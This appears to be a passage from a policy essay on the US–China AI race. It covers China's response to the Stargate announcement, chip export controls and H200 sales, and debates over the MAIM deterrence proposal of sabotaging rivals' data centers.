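On 21 January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a venture in which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle planned to spend up to $500 billion on American AI infrastructure. The announcement was public, so no one needed satellites to learn of the plan. If visible American building speeds up Chinese building, some sign of that should appear after this date.

Commentators in China noticed the Stargate announcement. Global Times' *US’ $500 billion AI infrastructure investment to intensify global competition* (2025) quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who thought Washington meant to use the next three to five years to widen its lead. Five days after the announcement, TechPowerUp's *The Empire Strikes Back* (2025) presented a 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) Chinese plan as a rival to Stargate. Xataka On's *China is Keeping a Close Eye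 on the Stargate Project* quoted financial analysts who expected China to invest significantly more in AI in response to American dominance.

The Chinese plans are much weaker evidence of a reaction. Governments rarely prepare a trillion-yuan program in five days. Global Times mentioned a new national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, but China had already set it up. The nickname "the Stargate of China" for a large computing site at Wuhu came from an executive at one of the site's suppliers, according to OODA Loop's *‘Stargate of China’ plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower*. Wuhu is part of a national program of computing hubs that Asia Financial dates to 2020.

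In June 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported that Beijing was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) found that officials had given the same figure in January 2025, when three agencies published guidelines for data infrastructure. This suggests that the plan was not a response to the year and a half of American construction before the Bloomberg report. Even if the agencies published the guidelines after Trump's announcement, they must have started work on them before it.

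The figure works out at about $60 billion a year. Trivium China compares it with the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies are expected to spend in 2026 alone, nearly 13 times as much. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Chinese companies also spend their own money. Still, if seeing American data centers go up had alarmed Chinese planners, their headline figure would probably have grown in those 18 months. Li, a Chinese commentator, drew the opposite lesson from Stargate in *“星际之门”困局需合作才能解* (roughly, "Only cooperation can end Stargate's troubles"). He pointed to the project's early problems with financing and tariffs, and argued that scale alone may not secure a lead in AI as it could in nuclear or space technology.

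There is better evidence that China reacted to American export controls. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes Beijing's support for domestic computing hardware as a response to them. The plan reported in June 2026 fits this explanation. It would require local suppliers to provide at least 80% of the technology, although The Standard noted that it was still in early discussions. Chinese officials seem to have responded more to the export controls than to what the United States built.

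### When a measured lead becomes an argument for pressing on

Discovering that a rival is weak can also encourage the stronger side to press its advantage. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. According to McGuire, it did so partly because it feared that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. He compared the companies' published plans and concluded that this fear was mistaken. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Even if Huawei made far more chips than most analysts expected, the total computing power it produced would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

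McGuire took this as a reason to keep the export controls. He calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. He wrote that the United States had a commanding lead and "no strategic rationale for giving it away".

During the missile gap, fear of Soviet strength led Americans to want more weapons. Fear of Chinese strength, by contrast, helped to relax the export controls on chips, and evidence of weakness supported keeping them. This is because the two policies have different purposes. A missile force protects a country against its rival, so it can be smaller if the rival is weak. Export controls are meant to hold a rival back, and they work best against one that can't make good chips of its own. Better information about Chinese chips therefore strengthens the case for the controls.

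Other analysts have used the measured lead in a similar way. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, and proposed computing power as the main measure of the competition. It described broad agreement that the United States must curb China's access to advanced chips, but also warned of "legibility theater", in which analysts measure whatever is easy to count. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* replied that the gap between the two countries' best models had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three months while chip controls grew tighter. Most estimates from 2026 are higher, at four to nine months, but even four months would be a large change.

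There is therefore good evidence that people use a known lead to argue for pressing on, but it is harder to show that the argument changed policy. The administration approved the H200 sales even though public figures already showed Huawei's weakness. Reports that China had caught up also led to calls for a greater American effort, so some people would probably have wanted to press on whatever the measurements showed.

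The Manhattan Project is an older example. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. *Winning Arms Races* points out that the project continued after its leaders had good reason to think there was no German bomb to beat. By then the project had money, staff and a weapon that was nearly ready.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American efforts to keep the lead provoke Chinese countermeasures. It forecasts that a cornered China would look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. This resembles one reading of 1962, in which Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba because Gilpatric had exposed his weakness.

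### Data centers as targets

A photograph that helps an analyst estimate a site's computing power also shows a military planner where the site is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, presents this vulnerability as a possible source of stability. Schmidt and Wang had both warned earlier that the United States might fall behind China. With Hendrycks, they argued that any state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

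"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate AI. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying, then secretly interfere with a training run, then openly attack a data center's computers or power supply, and finally bomb it. If every government expected this, none would gain much by racing for a decisive lead. To make the arrangement more stable, the paper recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear, build large data centers away from cities, and let rivals see enough of their projects to avoid attacking harmless ones.

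Sabotage of this kind requires the attacker to find the data centers, which is fairly easy for the largest ones, and to know that a rival is close to a dangerous advance. Coolers and power lines don't show that a rival is close, and OpenAI's progress in early 2026 went unseen outside the company for about nine months. Jason Ross Arnold made this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), using DeepSeek as an example of progress that monitoring large computing sites might miss. A government could fail to notice a breakthrough, or attack because it wrongly believed a rival had made one.

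In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds, and worried about escalation. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack first, over something a rival is building on its own territory. The damage would also be less certain. Suppose a rival could continue training at any of five sites, and each attack had an independent 80% chance of success. The chance of disabling all five would be 33%, and saved copies of the model might survive even then.

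David Abecassis of MIRI was more sympathetic to the idea. His *Refining MAIM* (2025) argued that governments would have to draw the line earlier and define it more clearly, to leave time to act before a project became dangerous. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence doesn't need certainty and that spies and hackers can see much of what satellites can't. The claim about spies and hackers is plausible for laboratories with thousands of employees and ordinary corporate security, but less so for a military project with a small, closely watched staff.

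The 2013 race model suggests another difficulty for MAIM, because sabotage that reduced the leader's advantage without stopping the race could make disaster more likely. With enmity at 1, a reduction from 0.8 to 0.2 would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%. MAIM would therefore have to deter both sides from running the last stretch of the race at all.

China can photograph American technology sites. On 1 June 2026 Changguang Satellite, a Chinese company that Washington had sanctioned for allegedly helping Iran, posted detailed pictures of Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara and Apple's in Cupertino. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*, reported that the company called them "routine satellite news". It had also posted pictures of a volcano, mines and World Cup stadiums. The photographs were little use for finding targets, because both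 headquarters are office campuses with public addresses, but some Americans may have taken the choice of subject as a message. A Chinese planner looking for data centers could start with the companies' announcements and Epoch AI's public database.

A government worried about sabotage would have good reason to disperse its chips or put them underground. Unlike the Soviet move into missile silos in the 1960s, this would also make the chips harder to count.
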